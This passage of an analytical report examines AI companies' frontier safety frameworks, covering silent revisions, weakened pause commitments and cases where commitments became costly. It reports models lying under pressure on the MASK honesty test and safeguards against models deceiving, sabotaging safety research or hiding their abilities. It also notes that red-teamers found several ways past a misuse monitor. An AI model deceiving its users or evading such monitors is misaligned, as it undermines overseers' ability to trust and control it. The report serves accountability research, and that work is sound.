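Researchers could use expert grades instead, such as those in the AI Safety Index. But the experts read the companies' policies before grading them. If well-written policies correlated with good grades, this might only show that experts like well-written policies. Crilly and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem with their rating agencies.

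The grammatical markers also work poorly for safety frameworks. A framework sets conditions on models that don't exist yet, so it is likely to use "will" and "if" throughout. Crilly would treat "will" as a warning sign and "if" as reassuring, but both are there because of the type of document. Words about risk are likewise unavoidable in a policy about catastrophes.

Specific wording is more useful, mainly because outsiders know what to check. xAI didn't keep to its limit on lying even though the limit was precise, but the Midas Project was able to point to the number.

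The method Lu and colleagues used transfers best to AI companies because it needs neither a large sample nor a theory of grammar. A researcher would list every promise that has a deadline and, after the deadline, record whether the company kept it, missed it or stopped mentioning it. AI companies have made some such promises, including the Seoul pledge and Anthropic's Roadmap goals.

The list has to start with the promises companies originally made. If the researchers had counted only the companies that reported on their targets, they would have found a failure rate of 12% and missed the 320 that had stopped reporting. A register of AI promises compiled from companies' current policies would likewise miss any promises that had since been dropped.

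AI companies are few enough that a handful of specialists can read every revision of their safety commitments, and newspapers report some of what these specialists find. Most companies with emissions targets escaped such scrutiny. The specialists are the single-issue observers that Crilly recommends. An AI company that lets a public promise lapse is more likely to have to explain itself than an airline that drops an emissions target, at least if the promise concerns something outsiders can see.

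### Why a known marker stops working

If researchers did find a reliable marker in AI policies, publishing it would give insincere companies a reason to copy it. Chortareas and colleagues note that talk is a costly signal only if the commitment has definite content, it burdens some types of company more than others, and something limits imitation. Writing "but not" instead of "and" burdens neither sincere nor insincere companies.

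Venegoni argues that grammar is harder to manipulate than content because it reflects mental habits. This is plausible for an executive answering questions in an interview, but less so for a published policy, which lawyers and communications staff can revise word by word. Anyone can also now ask a language model to rewrite a document in a different style, and AI companies are unusually well equipped to do this.

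A company's policy might say "We will build powerful models and keep them safe." An editor who has read Crilly could change this to "We will not release a powerful model if its risks are unacceptable, but we will never stop innovating." The new sentence contains "not", "if", "but" and "never", and it implies that two aims might conflict. But it doesn't restrict the company any further, because the company still decides which risks are unacceptable.

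A 2021 paper by Cao and three co-authors showed that companies adjust the wording of their reports to suit the algorithms that read them. Bingler and colleagues cite this as one reason they used a language model instead of counting keywords. Swapping a single word is less likely to change a language model's result than a keyword count, but the ClimateBERT classifiers are public, so a company could run a draft through them and keep editing until the score improved.

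A phrasing that signals sincerity can lose most of its value even if only some insincere companies copy it. Suppose 70% of sincere companies use a certain phrasing and 30% of insincere ones do. Seeing it multiplies the odds that a company is sincere by 70 ÷ 30, or about 2.3. If half of the insincere companies that lacked the phrasing adopt it, 65% of insincere companies will have it, and seeing it will multiply the odds by only 70 ÷ 65, or about 1.1.

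Specific promises are somewhat harder to fake. A number and a date let outsiders check whether a company kept its promise, which should worry a company that expects to fail more than one that expects to succeed. But this matters only if failure has consequences, and researchers could detect none for companies that missed their 2020 emissions targets. A company can also raise its average specificity score by promising a safety report every quarter while staying vague about what would stop a launch.

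A company can imitate a marker in its next policy, but it can't add one to an old policy that other people have saved. Lu and colleagues could count the 320 missing outcomes because CDP already had the companies' targets on record.

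## What successive versions of AI safety frameworks show

Lu and colleagues could count the missing emissions targets because someone had kept the originals. Old versions of a safety framework allow a similar check. A reader can look for each promise from the earlier version in the later one, see whether the company changed it, and check whether the company disclosed the change. In September 2026, Zhu did this systematically for twelve revisions by seven companies.

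### Why an edit might carry information

The best evidence that edits matter comes from finance. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared the successive quarterly and annual reports that American companies file with their regulator. A company can mostly repeat last year's text, so a rewritten passage usually means somebody had a reason to change it. Changes to annual reports predicted companies' later earnings, profitability and bankruptcies. Buying shares in companies that didn't change their reports and betting against those that did would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard risk factors explain. Share prices didn't react when the reports came out, which suggests investors hadn't noticed the changes.

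Cohen and colleagues had every regular filing from 1995 to 2014, whereas the AI companies have produced nineteen labelled revisions in total. A framework for a new technology is also supposed to change, so an edit to one is less surprising than an edit to an annual report, and probably less informative.

Privacy policies are a closer match, and the evidence from them is less encouraging. For *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020), Amos, Acar and colleagues collected 1,071,488 policies from the Internet Archive, taking one saved copy per website for each half-year, from more than 130,000 sites and over two decades. The most widespread changes of the 2010s came with the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, and the typical policy doubled in length over twenty years. But the longer policies were still a poor guide to what websites did. When Amos and colleagues compared how often the policies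 mentioned common tracking technologies with earlier measurements of websites' actual practices, they found that the policies left out much of the tracking.

### How Zhu compared the versions

Zhu's collection contains nine companion documents and 43 versions of the frameworks, including files that companies replaced without a new label. The labelled versions form nineteen consecutive pairs, and Zhu traced twelve for the main results. The other seven are the five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, Anthropic's version 2.1, and Google DeepMind's first revision. Leaving out the DeepMind revision matters because it softened the company's promise to put development on hold.

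For each pair, Zhu listed every commitment in the earlier version and looked for the passage in the later version that governed the same thing. A commitment that had been reworded or moved to another section still counted as the same one. Zhu then recorded whether the company had retained, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or had relocated it to a companion document or a list of recommendations. Zhu coded commitments with no predecessor as "added". The final table had 710 rows, 173 of them additions.

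Zhu counts a change only if it is material, and the coding of many changes depends on the rules for materiality. Zhu ranks obligations from "must" and "will" down through "intend to" and "may" to "recommend", and a move down this ranking is a weakening. For example, one company changed its framework from promising that it "will" update a safety case, its argument that a model is safe enough, to stating that it "may". Deleting an item from a list that begins with "including" is material because the list defines what the commitment covers, but deleting one from a list that begins with "for example" usually isn't. When a change makes a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu codes it as a weakening.

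Zhu then counted a change as announced if someone who had read only the company's account of the revision would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. If the account mentioned the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without saying how it had changed, the change counted as partly announced. Otherwise it counted as silent. Microsoft, for instance, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve months. Its changelog described the edit as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". This is a partial announcement because a reader learns that the timing changed but not that the reviews became less frequent.

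### How much the companies leave out

The silent revision rate has a strict form, which treats a partial announcement as silence, and a lenient form, which doesn't:

strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Zhu found 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's framework. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as unannounced, which gives 58 of 86, or 67%. The lenient rate counts only the 27 unmentioned changes, or 31%. One of the unmentioned changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Another moved Anthropic's plans for security audits into a separate compliance document.

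Eight of the twelve pairs have a revision account and therefore a rate.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
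| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The other four pairs belong to xAI, which made 88 material changes and explained none of them. Zhu leaves xAI's rate undefined because there is no account to check. Counting all 88 as silent would raise the overall strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%, so the headline figures slightly understate how often the industry makes silent changes.

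For about a third of all material changes, then, the company's account points to the right part of the document without describing the change. Whether that is a serious failing depends on what one expects from a changelog. A summary listing all 86 changes in Anthropic's version 3.0 would be tedious, and some of the changes are small. Companies look better when one counts by section instead of by commitment. On that basis, 49% of the changed sections count as silent under the strict reading and 20% under the lenient one.

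The style of the account made little difference. On the strict reading, 70% of changes were silent in narrative announcements and 61% in itemised changelogs, but with only eight pairs that gap could easily be chance. Accounts with more separate items tended to have fewer silent changes, and length helped less than the number of items.

A redline avoids the problem. To see how much difference this makes, Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions, from Anthropic's version 3.0 to 3.1, and then checked what Anthropic's two written summaries showed without the redline. Readers could not have identified two of the five material changes from the summaries alone. One concerned how the company uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports. Its changelog mentioned this change but didn't say how the rule had changed. The other affected which internal models a Risk Report has to cover, and neither summary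 mentioned it. Anthropic had described the edits it didn't list as "for style and clarity".

### More weakening than strengthening

Zhu found that 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. Nine of the twelve revisions had more weakenings than strengthenings. The overall share stays between 67% and 78% when any single company is left out, and falls to 70% without the 54 mixed changes that the coding rules classify as weakenings.

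The 75% is a share of the existing commitments that companies materially changed, not of all their commitments. The twelve earlier versions contained about 540 commitments, of which companies weakened roughly 43%, strengthened 14% and left the rest materially unchanged. The 75% also excludes the 173 commitments that companies added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48% of all material changes, and the frameworks would seem to have lost about as much as they gained.

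Neither way of counting is obviously right. A new promise to publish a report does not make up for a lost promise to stop training, but the totals count them equally. Meta added 57 commitments in its 2026 revision, far more than any other company, and strengthened slightly more of its existing ones than it weakened. Google DeepMind also strengthened more than it weakened in its latest revision. Anthropic weakened 56 of the 60 existing commitments it changed in version 3.0, and OpenAI weakened 30 of the 32 it changed in version 2.

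Weakenings were also silent more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%), but only on the strict reading. On the lenient reading, the figures are 33% and 30%, which is no real difference. Companies pointed to the clauses they had weakened about as often as those they had strengthened, but they were less likely to state the direction of the change when it was a weakening.

### The pause commitment in four versions

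Totals like these don't show what happened to the promises people cared about most, so it helps to follow one through successive versions. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

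In a footnote to the first version of its framework, Anthropic wrote that it would measure the danger of its models against a world without other advanced AI systems, to avoid a race to the bottom. It added that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the general promise with a procedure. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic couldn't put them in place immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that were quicker or simpler but gave the same level of assurance. If no interim measures were adequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete its weights.

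Zhu uses this as a prominent example of a silent weakening, in which the promise to pause becomes a promise to act promptly. That is a little too harsh, because the same section of version 2.0 still contained a pause. Anthropic said it would not train models at least as capable as the one that needed the stronger security, and that "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". The new pause was narrower than the old one, since it applied only to training and only when security measures were missing, but it was a definite condition that could have stopped work.

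Anthropic was also not quite silent about the pause. It opened the changelog for version 2.0 by saying that it was introducing more flexibility while maintaining its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". A reader would have concluded that the pause was unchanged. Whether that conclusion is fair depends on how much one thinks the interim measures weakened the pause. Zhu's coding scheme has no category for a company that mentions a commitment and says it hasn't changed when arguably it has.

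Version 2.2, from May 2025, kept the wording of the pause, but Anthropic edited a footnote on who the security standard had to stop. Previously, the only insiders the standard did not have to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Since the pause lasted only until Anthropic met the standard, an easier standard made a pause less likely. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that month. The company published a redline and explained its reasoning, but a reader who tracked only the pause clause would have missed the change.

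Anthropic removed the unilateral pause in version 3.0, released in February 2026, and explained why at length. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, and it can stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and it will delay until it matches their precautions. Anthropic does not promise to delay in the situation most people worry about, where several companies have similarly capable models and at least one of them is careless.

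This reverses the 2023 footnote, in which Anthropic said that rivals' dangerous models would not excuse its own. Anthropic now argues that pausing while rivals carry on could leave the world less safe. It also dropped its promise to delete weights. In version 3.1, the company added that it will "remain free to take measures such as pausing" even when its policy doesn't require a pause, which allows it to pause without committing it to do so. Version 3.4 still has the appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

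Zhu codes the removal of the pause as announced, which is a generous reading of the blog post that came with the new version. Anthropic wrote there that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments" but did not explicitly say that it had dropped the promise to pause. It was more direct in the introduction to the policy itself, where it explained that it "cannot commit to following" its recommendations for the industry "unilaterally". Zhu's rules allow an explanation inside the document to count as part of the account, so the code is defensible. Recoding the lost pause and the lost promise to delete weights as partly announced would raise the strict rate for this revision only from 67% to 70%.

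### Thresholds and consequences at other companies

Some revisions keep a commitment but make it harder to tell when it applies. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company said in its announcement that it had sharpened its definitions, but this one is less precise without the number and the dates.

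By Zhu's rules, the loss of "2x" might not count as material, since "e.g." marks it as an illustration. The loss of the baseline years is harder to dismiss. Another change may matter more, because the old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development this much, and the new one covers only a model that "has been used" this way. Under the old wording, DeepMind might have had to act on a test result, whereas under the new wording it could wait until the acceleration had happened. Not every framework has lost its numbers, since Anthropic's version 3.0 specified a doubling in its threshold for automated research.

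Meta changed its instruction for models that reach the high-risk level from "Do not release" in its first framework to "Deploy with mitigations" in version 2. The change is smaller than these labels suggest. The old framework also required Meta to reduce the risk to a moderate level, presumably so that it could then release the model. The new one still rules out external deployment unless Meta has strong additional evidence that its safeguards can withstand attacks. Zhu codes it as a mixed change, and therefore as a weakening. Meta announced the switch plainly in its changelog.

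OpenAI's changelog was more selective. Its twelve items included the exception for rivals' dangerous releases, but not the removal of a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" when OpenAI released models. That removal left only a clause about outside testing, which OpenAI can apply at its discretion. The changelog also didn't list a footnote that ordinarily exempts smaller or modified versions of a model from extra safeguards if the original fell below the High threshold. xAI replaced its numerical limit on lying with a general test of whether the risks are acceptable, without giving any account of the change.

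### How far to trust the coding

A Claude model did most of the first-pass coding, and its maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked 45 of the others, changing one. The same model later coded all the rows three more times, and Zhu rechecked the 249 rows where any of these runs disagreed with the existing codes. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. Zhu was the only human coder, and had designed the rules and knew what the study was looking for.

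The models agreed closely on whether a change was material and which way it went. They agreed less on whether the company had announced it, partly announced it or stayed silent. On that question, the two additional models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between coders where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions.

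Most of these disagreements were about the line between announced and partly announced, which affects only the strict rate. But when Zhu reconsidered the disputed rows, the lenient rate fell more, from 53% to 30%, because many changes went from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. It seems safest to say that companies' accounts don't give the direction of more than half of the material changes, and to treat the lenient figure as rough.

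The study also has no baseline. Nobody has calculated a silent revision rate for bank policies or aircraft manuals, so 64% could be ordinary. The study gives every change equal weight, whether the change removes a condition for halting development or makes a review annual.

The rate contains no information about whether companies follow their policies, since a company could publish a perfect redline and ignore the whole policy. This is its most important limit for judging which commitments bind.

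### Whether the silence is a sign of decoupling

Zhu argues that the pattern fits decoupling better than a rival explanation that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the Challenger space shuttle disaster. In Vaughan's account, specialisation prevents anyone in an organisation from seeing everything it is doing. The people who write a changelog would therefore miss changes outside their own area, but they should miss strengthenings and weakenings equally often. Under Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling, companies have a reason to be quieter about weakenings. Weakenings did go unmentioned more often, though Zhu stresses that the data don't reveal anyone's intentions.

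The inference is weaker than it looks. The gap disappears on the lenient reading, so it depends on the distinction between announced and partly announced changes, where the coders agreed least. It also depends heavily on Google DeepMind, which announced none of its 23 weakenings clearly but announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without the company's two revisions, 65% of weakenings and 59% of strengthenings are silent, and the gap shrinks from 18 points to about 6. The significance test for the overall gap treats every change as independent, although changes in the same revision share an author and an announcement. Zhu warns about this problem when comparing types of changelog, but it also applies to the overall gap.

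Additions are another difficulty, because 62% of them are silent on the strict reading. That share is lower than for weakenings, but companies that wanted to show off would surely mention more of their new promises.

Vaughan's explanation may also account for a gap in how often changelogs omit weakenings and strengthenings. A strengthened commitment often adds a named procedure, which is easy to summarize, while a weakened one may lose only a phrase in the middle of a sentence, which whoever writes the changelog could forget. If that is common, changelogs would omit weakenings more often even if nobody wanted them to. Nobody has tested this, but one could by comparing weakenings and strengthenings that involve edits of similar size.

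The companies were fairly open about some of their largest retreats. Meta announced that it had dropped "Do not release", OpenAI announced its exception for rivals' behaviour, and Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments. Across the collection, 53% of changes to clauses about what a company must do after a worrying test result were unannounced, compared with 78% of changes to clauses about internal governance. A company trying to hide bad news would probably have hidden the first kind more often. But journalists and watchdogs would have noticed the big changes anyway, so announcing them may have been the only sensible choice.

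The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that companies tend to describe a loosened rule in neutral words like "adjusting". Such wording is common in all kinds of corporate communication. It fits the view that commitments are mostly ceremonial, but it would also be unsurprising from a company that takes its policy seriously.

The evidence does not support the other two views any better. If companies revise their commitments because they have learned something, they should be able to explain the important changes. Anthropic did so in 2026, but in 2024 it narrowed its best-known promise while saying that it had kept it. The track-record view predicts that the same companies will repeatedly leave changes unexplained. xAI fits this pattern, having explained nothing in four revisions. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind have two revisions with a measured rate. Anthropic's strict rate rose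 from 56% to 67%, while DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

### What scores and word counts add

Grading each framework as it stands is quicker than tracing each commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from leaving out practices that other companies have already written down.

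The scores support the worry that tracking broken promises penalises the companies that promised most. Anthropic had the strongest text in December 2025, and two months later it published the revision with the most weakenings in Zhu's data. Cohere, which scored lowest, has no weakenings because it has published only one version.

Vague promises also leave less to weaken. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable". Stelling and colleagues point out that an explicit limit lets outsiders see when a company lowers its standards. They also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and they think outsiders can't easily tell this from legitimate adaptation unless the company explains its changes. Like Zhu, they judged documents, which they warn may not reflect what companies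 do.

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) uses word counts to study 424 articles published on OpenAI's website between December 2015 and July 2025, along with a smaller set of research publications. Only 16 of the articles used any form of the word "ethics". The count for "safe" and related words rose from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024, and the count for "risk" rose from 45 to 386. The paper concludes that OpenAI has absorbed ethics into a narrower language of safety and compliance, and describes the results as evidence of ethics washing.

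The counts can't support that last step because the study doesn't measure OpenAI's conduct, and the researchers call for work that compares the company's statements with its practices. The annual figures are also raw totals, so they would rise if OpenAI published more. Some of the words also changed meaning. "Policy" was frequent in 2017 largely because it is a technical term in reinforcement learning for the rule by which a system chooses its actions.

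Word counts are also a poor substitute for comparing versions, because a company can mention safety more often while weakening its commitments. OpenAI's website used the word "safety" most often in 2024, and in April 2025 the company published the revision that weakened 30 of the 32 existing commitments it materially changed.

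## What companies did when their safety commitments became costly

OpenAI's 2025 revision weakened nearly every existing commitment it materially changed, but the text can't show what the company does when a launch or a contract is at stake. Only an event in which keeping a commitment would mean losing money, time or political favour can show that. At least ten clauses have been publicly tested in this way since 2024, and in several cases the company published enough for readers to compare its promise with its conduct.

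### xAI's limit on lying

xAI (2025) worded its limit on lying in a way that left little room for argument: "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The MASK test has 1,000 questions. For each one, the tester puts the model in a situation that rewards lying, finds out separately what the model believes, and compares the two answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and contradicts it.

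xAI dated that framework 20 August 2025. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days later, gives a rate of 71.9% for the coding model that xAI released anyway, on the grounds that few people would use it as a general assistant. But in the same card, xAI says it ran the honesty test because people could use the model for general chat. It did not mention the limit.

A second breach has had less attention. Grok 4 Fast, released that September, was a general model that could answer with or without reasoning first. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), it lied 47% of the time with reasoning and 63% without. xAI couldn't use the coding defence for a general model, and it offered no other. A short instruction to be truthful cut the rates to 21% and 54%. xAI had said in its framework that it "directly instructs its models to not deceive", but according to the card, the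 deployed instructions for Grok 4 Fast included no such instruction, although xAI says elsewhere in the card that they did. xAI advised developers who cared about truthfulness to add the instruction themselves and keep reasoning on.

Grok 4.1 Thinking followed in November. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a rate of 49%, worse than the older Grok 4's 43%, although xAI had trained the new model to be honest. The model passed, but with 1,000 questions the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a slightly different set of questions could easily have put it over the limit. xAI also appears to have met its other numerical limit, which allowed models to answer fewer than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Its filter missed 3% of the biology questions and none of the chemistry ones, but those rates rose to 20% and 12% when the questioner tried to trick it.

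In December 2025, xAI (2025) repeated the honesty limit word for word in a new version of the framework, which it said complied with California's law. The following April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a rate of 27% on a modified version of MASK. xAI (2026) left both numerical limits out of the framework that took effect on 30 June.

xAI kept the limit in its text while its models were breaking it or barely passing, and removed it once they were passing comfortably, so the removal didn't rescue any launch that outsiders know about. xAI may have wanted to avoid trouble with later models, or it may have stopped trusting the benchmark. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published after the removal, describes its honesty result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". It reports a lying rate of 0.67%, but xAI had changed the grading so that obvious role-playing no longer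 counts as lying. That may be a fair correction, but it means nobody can tell how much of the fall from 27% came from a more honest model.

### OpenAI's ambiguous clause

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. That rating required OpenAI to put safeguards in place before the release (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold. A company trying to avoid its own rules could have used that uncertainty to justify applying no extra safeguards.

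To prevent misuse, OpenAI built a monitor that checks conversations for dangerous hacking and required people who often use the riskiest functions to verify their identity. Expert testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one part of this system. They found six methods that beat it on every example they were given, and the UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided not to delay the launch over the testers' results, given its other layers of protection.

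The dispute is about a different danger, that the model itself might misbehave. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that the framework also calls for safeguards against a model rated High in cybersecurity capability deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that it needed them only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. It said it had tried, in the safety report released with the model, to clarify the framework's ambiguous wording.

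Some of what OpenAI wrote in that report supports its critics. OpenAI said that it monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, and that this was not "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". It also admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. So OpenAI excused itself from the safeguards on the grounds that the model lacked an ability that OpenAI couldn't measure well. Midas pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

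OpenAI's view of the risk is reasonable, because a model that is good at hacking but can't carry out a long plan is probably not about to escape, and OpenAI had seen no sign that this one would try. But that is an argument for writing the condition into the framework before the launch. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". California's attorney general would not tell Nolan whether the office was investigating. The disputed wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI did not announce that it was rewriting the framework until August 2026.

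### Google's updated Deep Think

Google's case is harder to judge because the important facts are known only inside the company. Its framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google first defended the updated Deep Think by citing its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro.

Gallagher doubts that Deep Think was still running on the old model, but Google's answer is weak even if it was. Giving the same model more time to reason can make it much more capable. Deep Think's score on a reasoning test had more than doubled, which looks like a material increase in performance by any ordinary reading. Google's second answer, that it had run additional safety evaluations, is better. If it ran them before the launch and they covered the severe risks in the framework, it may have kept its promise without publishing the proof, though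 outsiders have only Google's word for that.

### Two Anthropic promises that fell due together

In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic said it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it wouldn't reach one level of danger with no plan for the next. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards. By then its policy described in broad terms which abilities would call for ASL-4, but did not contain the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had promised in 2023.

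A spokesperson said, correctly, that the 2023 policy was outdated because the October 2024 revision had changed what the levels meant. Anthropic had removed the promise seven months before it fell due, so the policy no longer required the company to keep it. The company discussed the change in its redline but did not flag it in the main version history. Keeping the promise would mostly have taken researchers' time, so this is a poor example of competition forcing a company to back down. Anthropic still served part of the promise's purpose by checking whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-4 safeguards, and it concluded that the model didn't.

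At the same launch, Anthropic did keep its promise to adopt the ASL-3 safeguards. Jared Kaplan told TIME that Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could not rule it out. It activated the safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional" step. Like OpenAI with GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic did not use the uncertainty as an excuse to avoid its commitment.

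It is less clear how much of a burden this was. The safeguards took a lot of work, but Anthropic did not have to give up a launch, because it released the model and the safeguards together. It had also narrowed the security standard about a week earlier, so the clause it kept was easier to meet than the previous version.

### Military work

The hardest public test of any company's limits came in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human control. It argued that its models weren't reliable enough for such weapons and that surveillance on that scale was incompatible with democratic values. In response, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors as well as with the Pentagon.

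Anthropic held to its limits. By late April, Axios (2026) was reporting that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation the government had imposed as a penalty and use Anthropic's newest models, including Mythos. A company can probably refuse a powerful customer more easily when the customer has trouble doing without the product. A smaller developer with the same clause might have given in.

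OpenAI and Google had already dropped broader restrictions. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it kept a rule against using its tools to develop weapons. It said some national security work fit its mission and cited a cybersecurity project with a Pentagon research agency. In February 2025 Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It cited global competition over AI and said democracies should lead.

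Google's pledge influenced at least one decision with a lot of money at stake before the company deleted it, so the deletion alone doesn't show that the pledge was empty. Google adopted the pledge in 2018, after employees protested against a project to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Later that year it withdrew from the bidding for a military cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles.

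Anthropic's two limits were narrow exceptions at a company that was otherwise glad to sell to the military, whereas OpenAI and Google had ruled out whole categories of work. Narrow limits let a company keep more of its potential revenue, so Anthropic's refusal to drop them doesn't necessarily show that it has more resolve. The dispute was also very public, and a reputation for refusing can help a company recruit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many joined because of "some responsible or positive practice". Even so, the designation was a large and immediate cost, and the benefits were uncertain when Anthropic chose to accept it.

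OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026, which Fortune reported, was a smaller sacrifice but followed more directly from a written clause. The GPT-5.3-Codex case in February involved the same framework and type of risk, but OpenAI read an unclear clause in its own favour. In August it did what a clearer clause required. The clearer wording may explain the difference. The break-in at Hugging Face may also explain it, because it happened between the two cases and made any breach of the framework much more embarrassing.

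### Restraint that no clause required

Anthropic has also held back in ways its policy did not require. In April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. It gave them access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. On 2 June it extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) from the American law firm Faegre Drinker. For those two months Anthropic gave up most of the sales it could have made from its best model. However, a restricted launch also has some commercial benefits, because it builds demand and postpones the expense of serving everyone.

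The second example came nine months after Anthropic removed the clause that would have required a pause in some circumstances. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

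The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That estimate measures the delay's effect on the world and is little guide to what Anthropic gives up. A six-week delay is long for a company in a close race, particularly one preparing to go public. A delay can set one developer back and still change very little if its rivals carry on, which was Anthropic's argument for dropping the clause.

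Amodei describes the company's measures as "voluntary and unilateral" and hopes to formalise them over time. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. So Anthropic now delays its work but declines to promise that it would do so again. The police agencies that practised community policing without a written policy were similar. Someone who had read only the February revision would have expected less restraint.

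Removing the clause may have made the delay easier. Under the old policy, a pause would have amounted to announcing that Anthropic had a dangerous model and inadequate safeguards. In November it could slow down without admitting either. But the leadership can end the delay whenever it likes, and the delay has barely begun. If a rival releases a much better model in December, no clause obliges Anthropic to wait until January.

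### Scoring the promises to the White House

All these cases became public because something went wrong or because a company announced what it was doing. A study that starts from a fixed list of promises avoids this selection bias. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues checked all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in 2024, against the eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023.

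They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, keeping the original wording. A company got one point for an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. Two researchers independently made each of the 480 scoring decisions and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

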